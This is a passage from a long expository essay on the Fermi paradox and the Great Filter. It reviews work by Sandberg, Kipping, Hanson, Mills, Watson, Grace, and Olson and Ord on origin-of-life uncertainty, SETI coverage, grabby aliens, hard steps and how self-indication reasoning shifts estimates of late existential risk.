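- the fraction of those that develop intelligence
- the fraction of intelligent civilizations that we could detect
- the number of years for which they stay detectable

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the usual practice of putting in one best guess for each factor creates the paradox.

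They show why with a made-up example. Suppose that nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at a star, and you know only that each lies between 0 and 0.2. If you use the midpoint, 0.1, for every factor, the chance is one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then hold about 100 civilizations, and the probability that it holds none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If you instead draw each factor at random from its range, and repeat this for many simulated galaxies, 21.45% of them are empty.

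Both methods give an average of 100 civilizations per galaxy. In the second, however, the average comes from a minority of very crowded galaxies, while many others have few civilizations or none. A few low factors are enough to leave a galaxy empty, and with nine factors this happens often. Using best guesses hides that possibility because it treats every factor as known exactly.

Sandberg and colleagues then apply the method to real estimates. Published values for the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy run from 0.0003 to 100 million. When they draw each factor at random from the published guesses and recombine them, the probability that we are alone is about 30% for the galaxy and about 10% for the observable universe. So a person who trusted the literature as a whole should not have been astonished by the silence.

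They think the literature is too confident, above all about the origin of life. The probability that life starts on a planet depends on how long suitable conditions last, how much suitable material there is, and how often life arises in a given volume of it. They put the uncertainty about the duration at three orders of magnitude and about the volume at 20 or more. The rate is even more uncertain. If life began with the chance assembly of a large molecule, the waiting time grows exponentially with the molecule's size, so being slightly unsure of the size means being enormously unsure of the rate. They represent the combined uncertainty with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centered on one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

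The average number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy is then 27 million, but the median is only 0.32. Before any evidence from the sky, the probability that we are alone is 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. The silence raises these probabilities by amounts that depend on what we take it to include:

| What we take the silence to show | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
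|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization at 1,000 stars studied | 53% | 39% |
| No galaxy-wide energy use in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No civilization has ever settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

A chemist might dispute the judgment that the spread is 50 orders of magnitude, but the exact figure matters less than it seems to. Even with every other factor at the most optimistic value in the literature, uncertainty about the origin of life alone keeps the probability of an empty galaxy at 41%. Moving the center of the curve up by ten orders of magnitude also makes little difference. To overturn the result, someone would have to show that life cannot be extremely rare, which nobody has done.

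It is less clear what this implies for humanity's future. Sandberg and colleagues find that the silence lowers the median probability of life arising by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but the median lifetime of a detectable civilization by at most a factor of about two. They conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct. But they let the lifetime vary over only eight orders of magnitude, and the fraction of civilizations that become detectable over only two, which limits how much the silence can change either estimate. The calculation for the last row of the table also assumes that civilizations settle the galaxy, and whether they do so is what we want to know about q. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion would fail if the fraction that become detectable were radically uncertain, or if the uncertainty about past steps were less than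 about seven orders of magnitude.

### The same silence with different beliefs about p

A late filter that stops 90% or even 99% of civilizations hardly helps to explain an empty sky if there are many civilizations, so a fairer test of the late filter includes a much more severe one from the start. Suppose you give a 10% probability to a late filter so severe that no civilization within sight ever gets through, and a 90% probability to q being one in ten. The severe filter makes an empty sky certain. If q is one in ten, the probability of an empty sky depends on what you believe about p. With 10²² planets, an empty sky is likely only if p is below about 10⁻²¹.

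| What you believe about p | Chance of an empty sky if q is one in ten | Probability of the severe late filter, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| It is one in a million | practically zero | practically 100% |
| Any order of magnitude from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻²⁵ | 19% | 37% |
| Any order of magnitude from 1 to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 79% | 12% |

In the first row, planets have produced 10¹⁶ human-stage civilizations, of which 10¹⁵ should have expanded. Since none is visible, you can be almost sure that something stops them all. In the last row, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.79, about 1.27, which moves the odds of the severe filter from 1:9 to 1.27:9. You see the same sky in every row, so the difference comes entirely from what you know about biology. People who find the Great Filter frightening often reason as if they were in the first row, but current knowledge about the origin of life seems much closer to the last.

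The result in the last row requires a universe far larger than the part we can see. If p were 10⁻⁵⁰ and the universe held only 10²² planets, almost certainly nobody would exist. In a universe that small, p would have to be high enough to produce us and, with q at one in ten, low enough to produce no expanding civilization. Values of p spanning only about one order of magnitude satisfy both conditions, compared with about 22 orders if the late filter is severe. The likelihood ratio would therefore be about 22, and the probability of the severe filter would rise from 10% to 71%. This is probably not a serious worry if the universe is infinite, as inflation generally implies, but it means that how much a very hard origin of life should reassure us depends on cosmology.

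### What the searches could have detected

The example also assumes that we would have noticed any expanding civilization. Suppose there is a 10% chance that we would have missed them all, perhaps because we are looking for the wrong thing. Even in the first row, where civilizations are plentiful, the silence is then at most ten times as likely with the severe filter as without it, and the probability of the filter rises from 10% to only 53%. More telescope time wouldn't help much if the mistake affects every search the same way.

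Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018), in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, treat the radio search as a space with eight dimensions, including position in the sky, distance, frequency, signal strength and when the signal arrives. They calculate that the large radio programs had together searched about the same fraction of this space as a hot tub or small swimming pool of water is of the Earth's oceans. An older estimate, which *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) cites, puts the fraction between 5 × 10⁻²⁶ and 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, depending on how long transmitters last.

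These fractions probably make the search look worse than it is. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) points out that they give every part of the space equal weight, including parts where there may be almost no chance of a signal. More concretely, a Breakthrough Listen survey of 692 stars could have detected a continuous narrow signal of about five trillion watts from any of them, within its range of frequencies. But Wright and colleagues calculate that its failure to find a signal is compatible with one-megawatt transmitters, broadcasting in all directions, scattered through space about a light-year apart, which is closer together than the stars in our neighborhood.

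A civilization like ours would be hard to notice. Sandberg and colleagues cite estimates that someone with equipment like ours could detect humanity's ordinary radio leakage from about 60 light-years away, and a deliberate signal like the Arecibo message from 100 to 4,800 light-years away. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across.

Astronomers can rule out much larger projects much farther away. A civilization that captured most of its galaxy's starlight would have to release that energy as heat, which infrared telescopes could detect. A survey of 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight, and only a few in which one could be using more than 50%. Wright and colleagues consider the 85% limit weak, because it is close to the most that any technology could achieve. The survey would have missed a civilization using a tenth of its galaxy's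 starlight.

Alien machines could also be much closer, within the Solar System. The usual argument that nobody has reached the Solar System assumes that visitors would have settled here permanently and conspicuously. Wright and colleagues note that humans can cross the Earth in days, yet most spots on its surface show no obvious sign of us. They also note that few people have looked for alien machines in the Solar System. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* concludes that we would learn more about quiet expansion by searching for small artifacts, for example in detailed images of the Moon, than by searching again for galaxy-sized power plants.

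So the Fermi observation is good evidence against civilizations that rebuild whole galaxies, weaker evidence against quiet expansion, and almost no evidence about whether distant civilizations survive at home.

### When expansion removes the people who would see it

We might also fail to see expanding civilizations, even if they are common, because they might prevent observers like us from arising wherever they go. In the 1970s and 1980s, Michael Hart and Frank Tipler argued from our own existence that nobody in the galaxy had ever launched self-copying probes. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extends the argument to the whole universe with a deliberately simple model in which some technology appears in a galaxy, takes it over, and spreads outward in a sphere. Kipping calls this an infection and assumes only that infected regions no longer produce observers like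 us.

The model's three parameters are how often an infection starts by itself in a given galaxy (the spawn rate), how fast it spreads, and the earliest time one could start. If evolution always takes as long as it did on Earth, and rocky planets existed from the beginning, that earliest time is 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. A more cautious choice is 7.3 billion years, which adds the age of the universe when the planets of Kepler-444, an 11-billion-year-old star, formed. The model also includes the expansion of space, which slows the spread considerably.

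| Speed | Earliest start after the Big Bang | How few galaxies need to start an infection for half the universe to be infected today |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 1 in 240,000 |
| A tenth of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 in a million |
| Close to light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 in a billion |

One in a billion galaxies is about one in 10²⁰ stars. The universe also changes abruptly from mostly empty to full as the spawn rate rises. The infected fraction is 1 − exp(−kλ), where λ is the spawn rate and k depends on the speed and the starting time. If a given spawn rate fills half the universe, a rate ten times higher leaves only about a thousandth of it untouched.

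Kipping explains why our existence alone doesn't show that such technology is extremely rare. In an infinite universe, some pockets remain untouched even if 99.999% of it is infected, and every observer like us will live in one. Under SSA, finding ourselves in an uninfected place is therefore almost no evidence about how much of the universe is infected.

Kipping reaches a different conclusion with SIA, but only by assuming that observers arise in proportion to the spawn rate, λ. The number of observers is then proportional to λ × exp(−kλ). Few civilizations arise when the spawn rate is low, and infections leave little room for them when it is high. The number of observers peaks when kλ is 1, at which point 63% of the universe is infected. Kipping takes this as tacit support for the existence of infections, but notes that other ways of suppressing observers could have the same effect.

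This assumption is strong because it fixes the share of civilizations that start an infection, which is close to what q measures. If that share can vary, a universe with many civilizations that almost never start an infection would contain even more observers, and SIA would favor that universe instead. The 63% figure is best read as an illustration of how observer counts and expansion interact, and Kipping himself describes the weighting as heuristic.

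### Why humanity seems early

Our early arrival is a second piece of evidence. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but about 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly two thousand times longer. If life can arise around small, long-lived stars, most of the time in which it could begin is still to come. How surprising our early arrival is depends on how the chance of evolving intelligent life changes with the time available. The physicist Brandon Carter developed the standard model of this relationship.

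In 1983, Carter noticed that the time humans took to appear was within a factor of two of the Sun's whole lifetime. Nothing obvious connects the pace of evolution with the rate at which a star burns. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should have appeared when the Earth was young. But if it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, it evolves on very few planets, and tends to appear late on those. Carter suggested that evolution required a small number of "hard steps", each of which would on average take longer than the planet stays habitable.

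If there are n hard steps and a habitable period of length T, the chance of completing them all is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for ten times as long has a million times the chance. On the rare planets where all the steps are completed, they are on average evenly spaced, with the same interval left at the end, however much they differ in difficulty. Cancer researchers had already used the same mathematics in 1953. A cell usually needs six or seven mutations to become cancerous, each of which would normally take much longer than a lifetime. But a body has about 30 trillion cells, so one of them often acquires all the mutations, and the risk climbs steeply with age.

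*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses the even spacing to estimate n, the number of hard steps. Earth will be habitable for complex life for about 5.4 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain. If 1.1 billion years is a typical interval, there were about four hard steps. Using the interval before life first appeared, about 0.4 billion years, gives about twelve. The paper takes six as a cautious middle value. It then combines this with how stars form and how long they last, and finds that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless n is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Even if planets stay habitable for no longer than 10 billion years, six hard steps put us among the first 11% of advanced life to appear.

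Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by a deadline. In their model, some civilizations, which they call "grabby", expand quickly, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent others from arising there. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, then any civilization that arises in empty space must do so early, however long small stars last. The model has three parameters. The number of hard steps determines how quickly the chance of a new grabby civilization rises with time. They estimate how often such civilizations arise by assuming that our own date is a typical time for one to begin. They estimate how fast these civilizations expand from the fact that we see none. If they expanded slowly, we would probably see huge regions they had changed, but if they expanded at close to the speed of light, they would arrive soon after their light did, leaving us little time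 to see them. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit the evidence badly.

On these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. There is about one such civilization per million galaxies, or one per 10¹⁴ stars on their count of 100 million stars in an average galaxy. Wilman and colleagues derive a much lower rate, one in 10²², from an empty observable universe. But we see distant regions as they were long ago, so an empty sky is compatible with a much weaker Great Filter than the simple Npq calculation suggests.

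Hanson and colleagues also ask how many quiet civilizations there are for each grabby one. If every grabby civilization begins as a quiet one, a ratio of R to 1 means that a quiet civilization has one chance in R of becoming grabby, so 1/R plays much the same part as q. With six hard steps and quiet civilizations that last a million years, the ratios are:

| To expect at least one other quiet civilization... | R must be above |
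|---|---|
| active somewhere on our past light cone (where and when its light could reach us now) | 1,000 |
| at any time in the history of our galaxy | 10,000 |
| active in our galaxy now | 10 million |

This table shows what would have to be true for our galaxy to contain other civilizations, not that humanity's chances are poor. Someone who thinks humanity has a 40% chance of expanding, which is about what respondents to one Twitter poll thought, should conclude that there has probably never been anyone else in the galaxy. The silence is consistent with that view. If astronomers did detect a living civilization in our galaxy, the model would suggest that only about one in ten million such civilizations ever expands, so a radio signal would be much worse news for humanity's prospects than a microbe on Mars.

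The argument from earliness implicitly depends on which rule we use to reason about observers. Being early is surprising only if we are a random draw from all the civilizations that will ever exist, which is SSA with a broad reference class. Under SIA, a hypothesis doesn't become less likely because it implies that many others will come later, so we don't need a deadline to explain why we are early. The argument from the empty sky doesn't depend in the same way on comparing ourselves with later civilizations, so we can accept one argument without the other.

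### Whether there were any hard steps

*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) questions whether the model's hard steps were improbable. The usual candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. Biologists often infer that these were improbable because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer three other explanations for that pattern. Earlier or later examples may have died out without leaving a trace. The first organisms to make the change may have prevented rivals from evolving by occupying all the available space. Or they may have destroyed the conditions that made the change possible, as oxygen from photosynthesis destroyed the chemistry in which life began.

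An amoeba called *Paulinella* shows how easily evidence that an evolutionary step happened twice could disappear. The ancestors of plants and algae acquired their light-harvesting structures by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists thought this had happened only once until they found that *Paulinella* had absorbed a different bacterium in much the same way about 100 million years ago. They know of three such species, compared with more than half a million species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody today would know that the step had happened twice.

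Carter rejected the idea that intelligence evolves easily because he could think of no reason why it would then have taken so long. Mills and colleagues propose that conditions on Earth didn't allow it earlier. Humans can live permanently only where oxygen is at least 53 to 59% of its present level, and the atmosphere has reliably met that condition for only about the last 9% of the planet's history. Complex cells and animals needed less oxygen, but even that was absent for roughly the first half. On this account, each step happened reasonably soon after conditions allowed it, and we appeared late because the conditions we needed arose late.

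They weaken the inference from "it happened once" to "it was improbable", which was the main reason for confidence in particular hard steps. They don't claim to have falsified the hard-steps model, and they don't show that life starts easily. A planet might need luck to develop the right atmosphere, in which case the improbability moves from biology to geology and p stays low.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that the environment caused long delays but keeps the hard steps. In the original model, the last of n steps should come on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period. Humans appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period, which gives n = 4. Watson then adds about 1.5 billion years in which no step could occur because the planet was still changing in response to earlier ones. The same calculation now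 gives between two and three steps. One is the appearance of humans, and the others are probably oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and complex cells. Watson doubts that the origin of life was a hard step, since it seems to have happened early.

Fewer hard steps weaken the case that we are early but don't remove it. With two hard steps and planets that stay habitable for up to 20 billion years, Hanson and colleagues still place humanity among roughly the first tenth of advanced life. If there were no hard steps, as Mills and colleagues suggest, this calculation would have no basis. Partly for this reason, Kipping's model doesn't use hard steps, so its result that the universe fills abruptly would still hold without them.

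The dispute matters more for q. If the early steps were all easy and planets like Earth are common, p is high and we are near the first row of the worked example, where the silence points strongly to a late filter. (Wright, a co-author of Mills, would reply that the search has hardly begun, though this is a stronger objection for radio signals than for galaxy-wide construction.) If Watson is right, two or three rare accidents may account for a large part of the filter. We can't infer how large a part from their timing, because hard steps on successful planets take about the same time whether they are slightly or extremely improbable.

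In the coming decades, we may be able to test these two views with telescopes that analyze the atmospheres of distant planets. Mills and colleagues predict that oxygen-rich atmospheres will be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Watson predicts that we will almost certainly find none, although planets with simple microbial life may be common. Oxygen alone would not be enough evidence, because it can build up without life, but oxygen together with methane would be hard to explain without life. Finding both gases on several planets would be worse news for humanity than finding microbes. It would rule out both the origin of life and photosynthesis as explanations for the empty sky, though the rarity of complex cells or human intelligence could still explain it.

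## The empty sky when hypotheses are weighted by observers

Ordinary reasoning about the empty sky raises the probability of an extremely severe late filter only from 10% to about 12% for someone who spreads their belief about p over a hundred orders of magnitude. If the same person accepts SIA, the probability rises to practically 100%.

The difference comes from how many civilizations each hypothesis allows. If the late filter stops everyone, p can be as high as 1 and the sky will still be empty. If q is one in ten, p can't be much above 10⁻²¹, or we would see somebody. The severe late filter therefore allows about 10²¹ times as many people in our position, and SIA multiplies the odds of that filter by the same number.

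### Grace's argument

Katja Grace, then an undergraduate, published this argument in March 2010 in *SIA doomsday*. She imagines three possible worlds, each with three planets. In every world exactly one planet colonizes space, but the filter stops the other two at a different point in each.

| Where the filter lies | Planets that reach simple life | Planets that reach the human stage | Planets that colonize space |
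|---|---|---|---|
| Before life | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between life and intelligence | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Between intelligence and colonization | 3 | 3 | 1 |

If the three worlds start out equally likely, SIA first weights them by their total populations, 3:5:7. You then learn that you are at the human stage, which changes the ratio to 1:1:3 and gives the late filter a probability of 60%. With a realistic number of planets, the 3 would be enormous and the late filter would be almost certain.

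SIA can make a large late filter likely even if you start out thinking it very improbable. In a passage that Xu quotes, Grace supposes that you give only a one-in-a-billion probability to half the filter lying ahead, and are otherwise sure that the late filter is no worse than one in ten. After applying SIA, you should be fairly confident of the large late filter. For example, suppose the total filter is 10²². If half of it (on a logarithmic scale) lies ahead, p and q are both 10⁻¹¹. If q is one in ten, p is 10⁻²¹. The large late filter therefore implies 10¹⁰ times as many human-stage civilizations, which changes the odds from a billion to one against it to ten to one in its favor, a probability of about 91%.

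SIA also gives a reason to think that p isn't extremely low, which the silence alone could not. It raises the estimate of p until p × q reaches the limit set by the empty sky. A weaker early filter has to mean a stronger late one only once that limit is reached.

Many people had liked SIA because it cancels the doomsday argument. But *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, which Grace adapted from her thesis, explains why the cancellation fails here. We don't know how many creatures live at our own stage on other planets or how many will live at later stages, and SIA gives more weight to hypotheses on which our own stage is crowded. Hanson, who had relied on SIA to reject the doomsday argument, redrew Grace's diagram in *Very Bad News* and wrote that he was drastically raising his estimate of existential risk.

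### A formula for the shift

Grace's diagram does not represent time or space. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, rebuilt the argument using a model of an expanding universe, where civilizations arise at different times and spread at a finite speed. The derivation has five steps.

1. Human-stage civilizations appear at random places at a rate set by γ. The rate also varies over time with the formation of Earth-like planets, after a delay of several billion years for evolution. A fraction q of these civilizations expand, so expanding ones appear at a rate set by γq.
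2. Each expanding civilization fills a growing sphere. If v is its speed as a fraction of the speed of light, the volume of the sphere is proportional to v³.
3. Pick any point in space. The expected number of expanding civilizations that could have reached it by now is γqv³s, where s is a constant that combines the size of the region from which light could have arrived with the history of planet formation. Since these civilizations arise independently, the probability that none has arrived is exp(−γqv³s). This is also the share of space that is still unoccupied.
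4. Under SIA, each combination of γ, q and v gets a weight proportional to the number of civilizations that find themselves where we do, at the present time and in unoccupied space. That number is proportional to γ × exp(−γqv³s).
5. Nobody knows γ to within many orders of magnitude, so Olson and Ord give it a log-uniform prior, whose density is proportional to 1/γ. This cancels the γ in front of the exponential. Adding up over all values of γ then gives

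∫ exp(−γqv³s) dγ = 1/(qv³s)

The constant s is the same for every hypothesis and drops out. Whatever you believed about q and v beforehand, you should now divide by q and by v³, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

P(q) → P(q)/q  and  P(v) → P(v)/v³

The reason is that if civilizations are half as likely to expand, twice as many can arise before space fills up, so twice as many are in our position. The severe filter in the opening example gained a factor of 10²¹ in the same way.

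### How far q falls

Suppose you think q is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, so that its expected value is 0.5. Dividing by q gives the two values weights of 1/0.9 and 1/0.1, or about 1.1 and 10. The probability that q is 0.1 rises to 90%, and the expected value of q falls to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

That figure is the harmonic mean of 0.9 and 0.1. Under SIA, the new expected value of q is always the harmonic mean of the old distribution, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/q. Harmonic means are very sensitive to small values. If you are 99% sure that q is 0.9 but give a 1% probability to its being 0.0001, your expected value falls from 0.89 to about 0.01.

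So the answer depends heavily on the lowest value of q that you are prepared to consider. A uniform prior between some minimum and 1 shows how much:

| Lowest q allowed | Expected q before SIA | Expected q after SIA | Median q after SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 55% | 39% | 32% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 21% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 11% | 1% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 50% | 4% | 0.001% |

In the third row, the prior gives only about a 1% probability that q is below one in a hundred, and SIA raises it to 50%. If the minimum is zero, the weights add up to infinity unless γ is limited, which it is, because a universe can't have more civilizations than planets. In the simple model with 10²² planets, lowering q below about 10⁻²² doesn't allow any more civilizations, and the expected value of q settles at about 2%.

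Someone who is unsure even of the order of magnitude of q lowers their estimate much more. If their prior is log-uniform with a minimum of one in ten thousand, the expected value of q falls from 11% to less than 0.1%.

Cook (2022), in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, obtained the same division by q from a more detailed model that includes hard steps and how long planets stay habitable. In the simulated world that best fits SIA, about 2.5% of civilizations like ours expand. But this figure depends heavily on Cook's prior, which ruled out any value below 1%. The direction of the shift is much more certain than its size.

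### Which risks go up

A low q could be harmless, for example if most civilizations survive happily and stay at home. Olson and Ord found that the whole shift can't go to explanations of this kind.

They split q into the chances of passing several independent obstacles, so that q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. Dividing by q then means dividing by each of these chances, so P(q₁) becomes P(q₁)/q₁, and likewise for the rest. If q₁ is the chance of surviving until large-scale expansion becomes possible, and q₂ is the chance that a survivor expands, you should become more pessimistic about both.

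This applies only to universal risks, the dangers that every human-stage civilization faces. A comet on course for Earth doesn't stop anyone else from expanding, so it leaves no extra room for civilizations like ours, and SIA gives no reason to think the comet is more likely to hit.

How much each risk rises depends on how unsure you were about that risk in particular. Suppose you think q₁ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, and q₂ equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.01. The expected chance of survival falls from 70% to 64%, while the expected chance that a survivor expands collapses from 46% to 2%. If you had been certain that the chance of survival was 0.9, it would not have moved at all. A dramatic fall in q is therefore compatible with a small rise in the risk of extinction, provided your beliefs about survival don't have a long tail of very low values. (An AI that replaces its makers and then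 expands does not lower q, which complicates the application to AI.)

### Why searching the sky doesn't help

Better telescopes would make no difference for q in this model. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, had already calculated what someone who accepts SIA should expect to see. The probability that at least one expanding civilization is visible is 1 − v³. If civilizations expand at half the speed of light (v = 0.5), this is 87.5%, with an average of seven in view.

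The probability that a perfect survey finds nothing is therefore v³. This is small if expansion is slow, since slow civilizations are visible long before they arrive, so an empty survey is strong evidence for fast expansion. Updating on this evidence cancels the division by v³ and returns you to what you believed about v at the start. But v³ does not depend on q, so an empty sky is just as probable if q is 0.9 as if it is 0.1, and the likelihood ratio is 1.

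Finding expanding civilizations would not help either. A survey of them measures how often they appear, which is γ × q, and the same count could come from many civilizations that rarely expand or from a few that usually do. We could separate γ from q by also counting civilizations at our own stage, but those are far harder to see.

Under SIA, the silence therefore adds surprisingly little evidence, whereas on ordinary reasoning it was the evidence that might lower q. Most of the update under SIA comes from the fact that we exist in a place nobody has taken over, which we knew before anyone built a radio telescope.

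The only observation in the model that reverses the shift is humanity reaching "E-Day", Olson and Ord's term for the day it begins to expand through space. The probability of reaching E-Day is q, so observing it multiplies P(q)/q by q, which gives back P(q). In the two-value example, the odds between 0.9 and 0.1 would return to even. Olson and Ord point out that this evidence would come too late to guide anyone through the dangers before E-Day.

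### A test with spacecraft

Dividing by v³ has a more drastic effect than dividing by q, and Olson and Ord use it to propose a test. If, before applying SIA, you think the fastest practical speed for expansion is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 times the speed of light, SIA makes you 99.9% sure of the slow speed, because 0.9³ is 729 times 0.1³. They therefore predict that fast spaceflight will prove surprisingly hard. If very high speeds start to look practical, either SIA or the cosmological model is wrong, and the pessimism about q loses its support because it comes from the same calculation.

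The prediction is weaker than it sounds because we have already looked at the sky. Olson and Ord leave open what share of the visible expanding civilizations existing surveys should have noticed. By their formula, the probability of the slow speed is 98.5% if that share is 1%, 88% if it is 10%, and only 63% if it is half. The prediction is therefore very weak for someone who thinks expansion would be conspicuous.

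Olson and Ord named Breakthrough Starshot as the project to watch. The investor Yuri Milner announced it in 2016 with a pledge of $100 million. It aimed to use ground-based lasers to push probes weighing about as much as a paperclip to a fifth of the speed of light. They expected "a set of frustrating, unforeseen difficulties" and a top speed not far above the target.

Starshot is now on hold. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*, from October 2025, describes a project that ran out of money and attention. One of the project's physicists estimates that it spent about $4.5 million. Benford (2026), who led the sail team, disputes the article's tone and that figure in *Starshot is a Success*. He puts the cost at about $25 million and maintains that the project finished its first phase and paused in 2024 to reorganize.

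According to both accounts, the researchers found no fundamental flaw in the plan, which is what matters for the test. They did find many difficulties. For example, the price of laser power has to fall from about $100 per watt to a few cents, and one early participant thought a launch was 30 or 40 years away. But the team had expected such problems, having listed about 30 of them at the outset. Benford concedes that the solutions exist only as concepts and still need experiments.

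A pause for lack of funds is about as likely whether the maximum speed of expansion through the universe is high or low, so it is almost no evidence for SIA. We would have learned little even from a successful launch, because a Starshot probe would fly past its target, whereas a machine that settles other galaxies has to slow down on arrival and build copies of itself.

### Does it matter when civilizations arise?

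Stuart Armstrong, who proposed anthropic decision theory, at first accepted Grace's argument but later objected that it leaves out time. An empty sky would suggest only that we were early if we had evolved two thousand years after the galaxy formed, but it would be overwhelming evidence of a filter if we had evolved after a trillion years. Armstrong concluded that we should count only the civilizations that reach our stage at about the same time as we do. But he argued that knowing many civilizations exist at our stage now does not let us predict what will happen to them.

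He gave an example of a universe in which life everywhere takes billions of years to start and then never fails. It would now be full of civilizations like ours, all about to expand. SIA favors this universe too, though it has no filter.

Grace replied that the argument depends only on the present and the past. If SIA shows that the filter has so far come after our stage, it probably still does. Armstrong's example works only if civilizations were rare until very recently and became common just as we arrived. That is possible, but most people would give it a very low prior. If many civilizations exist now, there were probably many a hundred million years ago, and none of those has reached us.

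Olson and Ord's model supports Grace on this point. It counts only civilizations that appear 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as ours did, and lets their rate vary with the history of planet formation, but it still produces the division by q.

Armstrong's other complaint, that the result depends on the prior, was stronger. He described sets of worlds in which SIA leaves the odds of a late filter unchanged because some of the worlds with early filters are also crowded. Grace answered that these cases work by making the early-filter worlds larger, and that SIA favors a late filter among worlds of any given size. I think that is a fair reply to his examples.

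But the shift requires beliefs about γ and q to be independent, and they may not be. In Verendel and Häggström's correlated prior, p and q are equal and could have any order of magnitude down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A silent sky with 10²² planets then gives an expected q of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. SIA raises this to about 6 × 10⁻¹², because civilizations do better in universes that have more of them. Such a tight link is hard to believe, but a weaker one would still soften Grace's conclusion.

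### An objection that its author withdrew

Brian Tomasik raised a different doubt in *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?*. You know a great deal about your planet, including its mass, history and soil chemistry. No other planet within any reasonable distance matches that description, so nobody on those planets could be having your experiences. There is exactly one place nearby where you could be, whether the filter is early or late, so the number of other civilizations would seem irrelevant.

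Tomasik later realized that his mistake was comparing "the filter is early and you exist on Earth" with "the filter is late and you exist on Earth", which builds your existence into both hypotheses. Suppose there are four planets, including Earth, and only one of them gets life if the filter is early, while all four do if it is late. If you are bound to exist whenever Earth has life, the probability that you exist is 1/4 with an early filter and 1 with a late one. Your existence therefore favors the late filter by a factor of four, even though there is never more than one of you.

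Armstrong has since made the same point about SIA in general. When a universe contains no exact duplicates of you, SIA amounts to ordinary updating on the fact that you exist, as an outsider would do on learning it. This makes the argument look much less exotic, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks that you, unlike the outsider, could never have learned that you didn't exist.

### Simulated observers

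Xu, drawing on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, accepts the logic of the argument but tries to reverse its conclusion. Grace counts people on planets, but an expanding civilization might also run computer simulations of earlier history, whose inhabitants would have the same evidence as us. In his simulation argument, Bostrom claims that at least one of three things is true: civilizations like ours almost always die out before they can run such simulations, those that could run them almost never do, or we are almost certainly living in one.

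SIA strongly favors the third possibility, because it contains the most observers like us. Xu supposes that, per galaxy, an expanding civilization would create a trillion simulated people in our apparent situation for every real one in a universe of short-lived civilizations. SIA then favors expansion with simulations over Grace's late filter by a trillion to one. Even if you think there is only a one-in-a-million chance that simulated people could be conscious, the odds are still about a million to one.

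The number of simulated people depends on how much of the universe's material expanding civilizations can use. It nears its maximum once these civilizations are common enough to reach almost all of that material, which takes roughly one for each region that a single civilization could eventually fill. This approximately fixes p × q but barely constrains q itself, so Xu concludes that SIA does not support a strong view about late filters in unsimulated reality.

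Cook found the same thing when he added simulations to his model, and wrote that SIA then "does not imply doom". A commenter on Cook's report replied that it still implies doom for us. If we are in a simulation, it is probably a short one, since simulating a civilization that fills galaxies would take far more resources than simulating one like ours. If we are not, the simulated people drop out of the calculation and we divide by q again. Cook agreed, but wanted to distinguish between someone switching off a simulation and an AI taking over a real Earth.

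That distinction seems right, and it matters for assessing risk because the prospect of being switched off is no evidence that AI, or anything else we build, is dangerous. To recover Grace's conclusion about real dangers, you have to assume that we are not simulated, which is almost certainly false under SIA. There may be practical reasons to assume it anyway, since our choices probably have larger consequences if we are real, but the conclusion then no longer follows directly from SIA.

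### What the argument requires

Grace (2010) argues in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* that we don't need to settle which rule is correct. She found that SIA, SSA and Neal's full non-indexical conditioning all raise the estimated risk of extinction, though SSA does so only with some choices of parameters. In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, her summary of the thesis, she concludes that anyone who thinks one of the three is probably right should be more worried about extinction.

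There are other options besides these three. Under Brewer and colleagues' rule, the factor of γ cancels if the reference class contains only civilizations like ours. And if Thomas is right that our judgments of plausibility usually need no further correction, multiplying by γ counts the same evidence twice.

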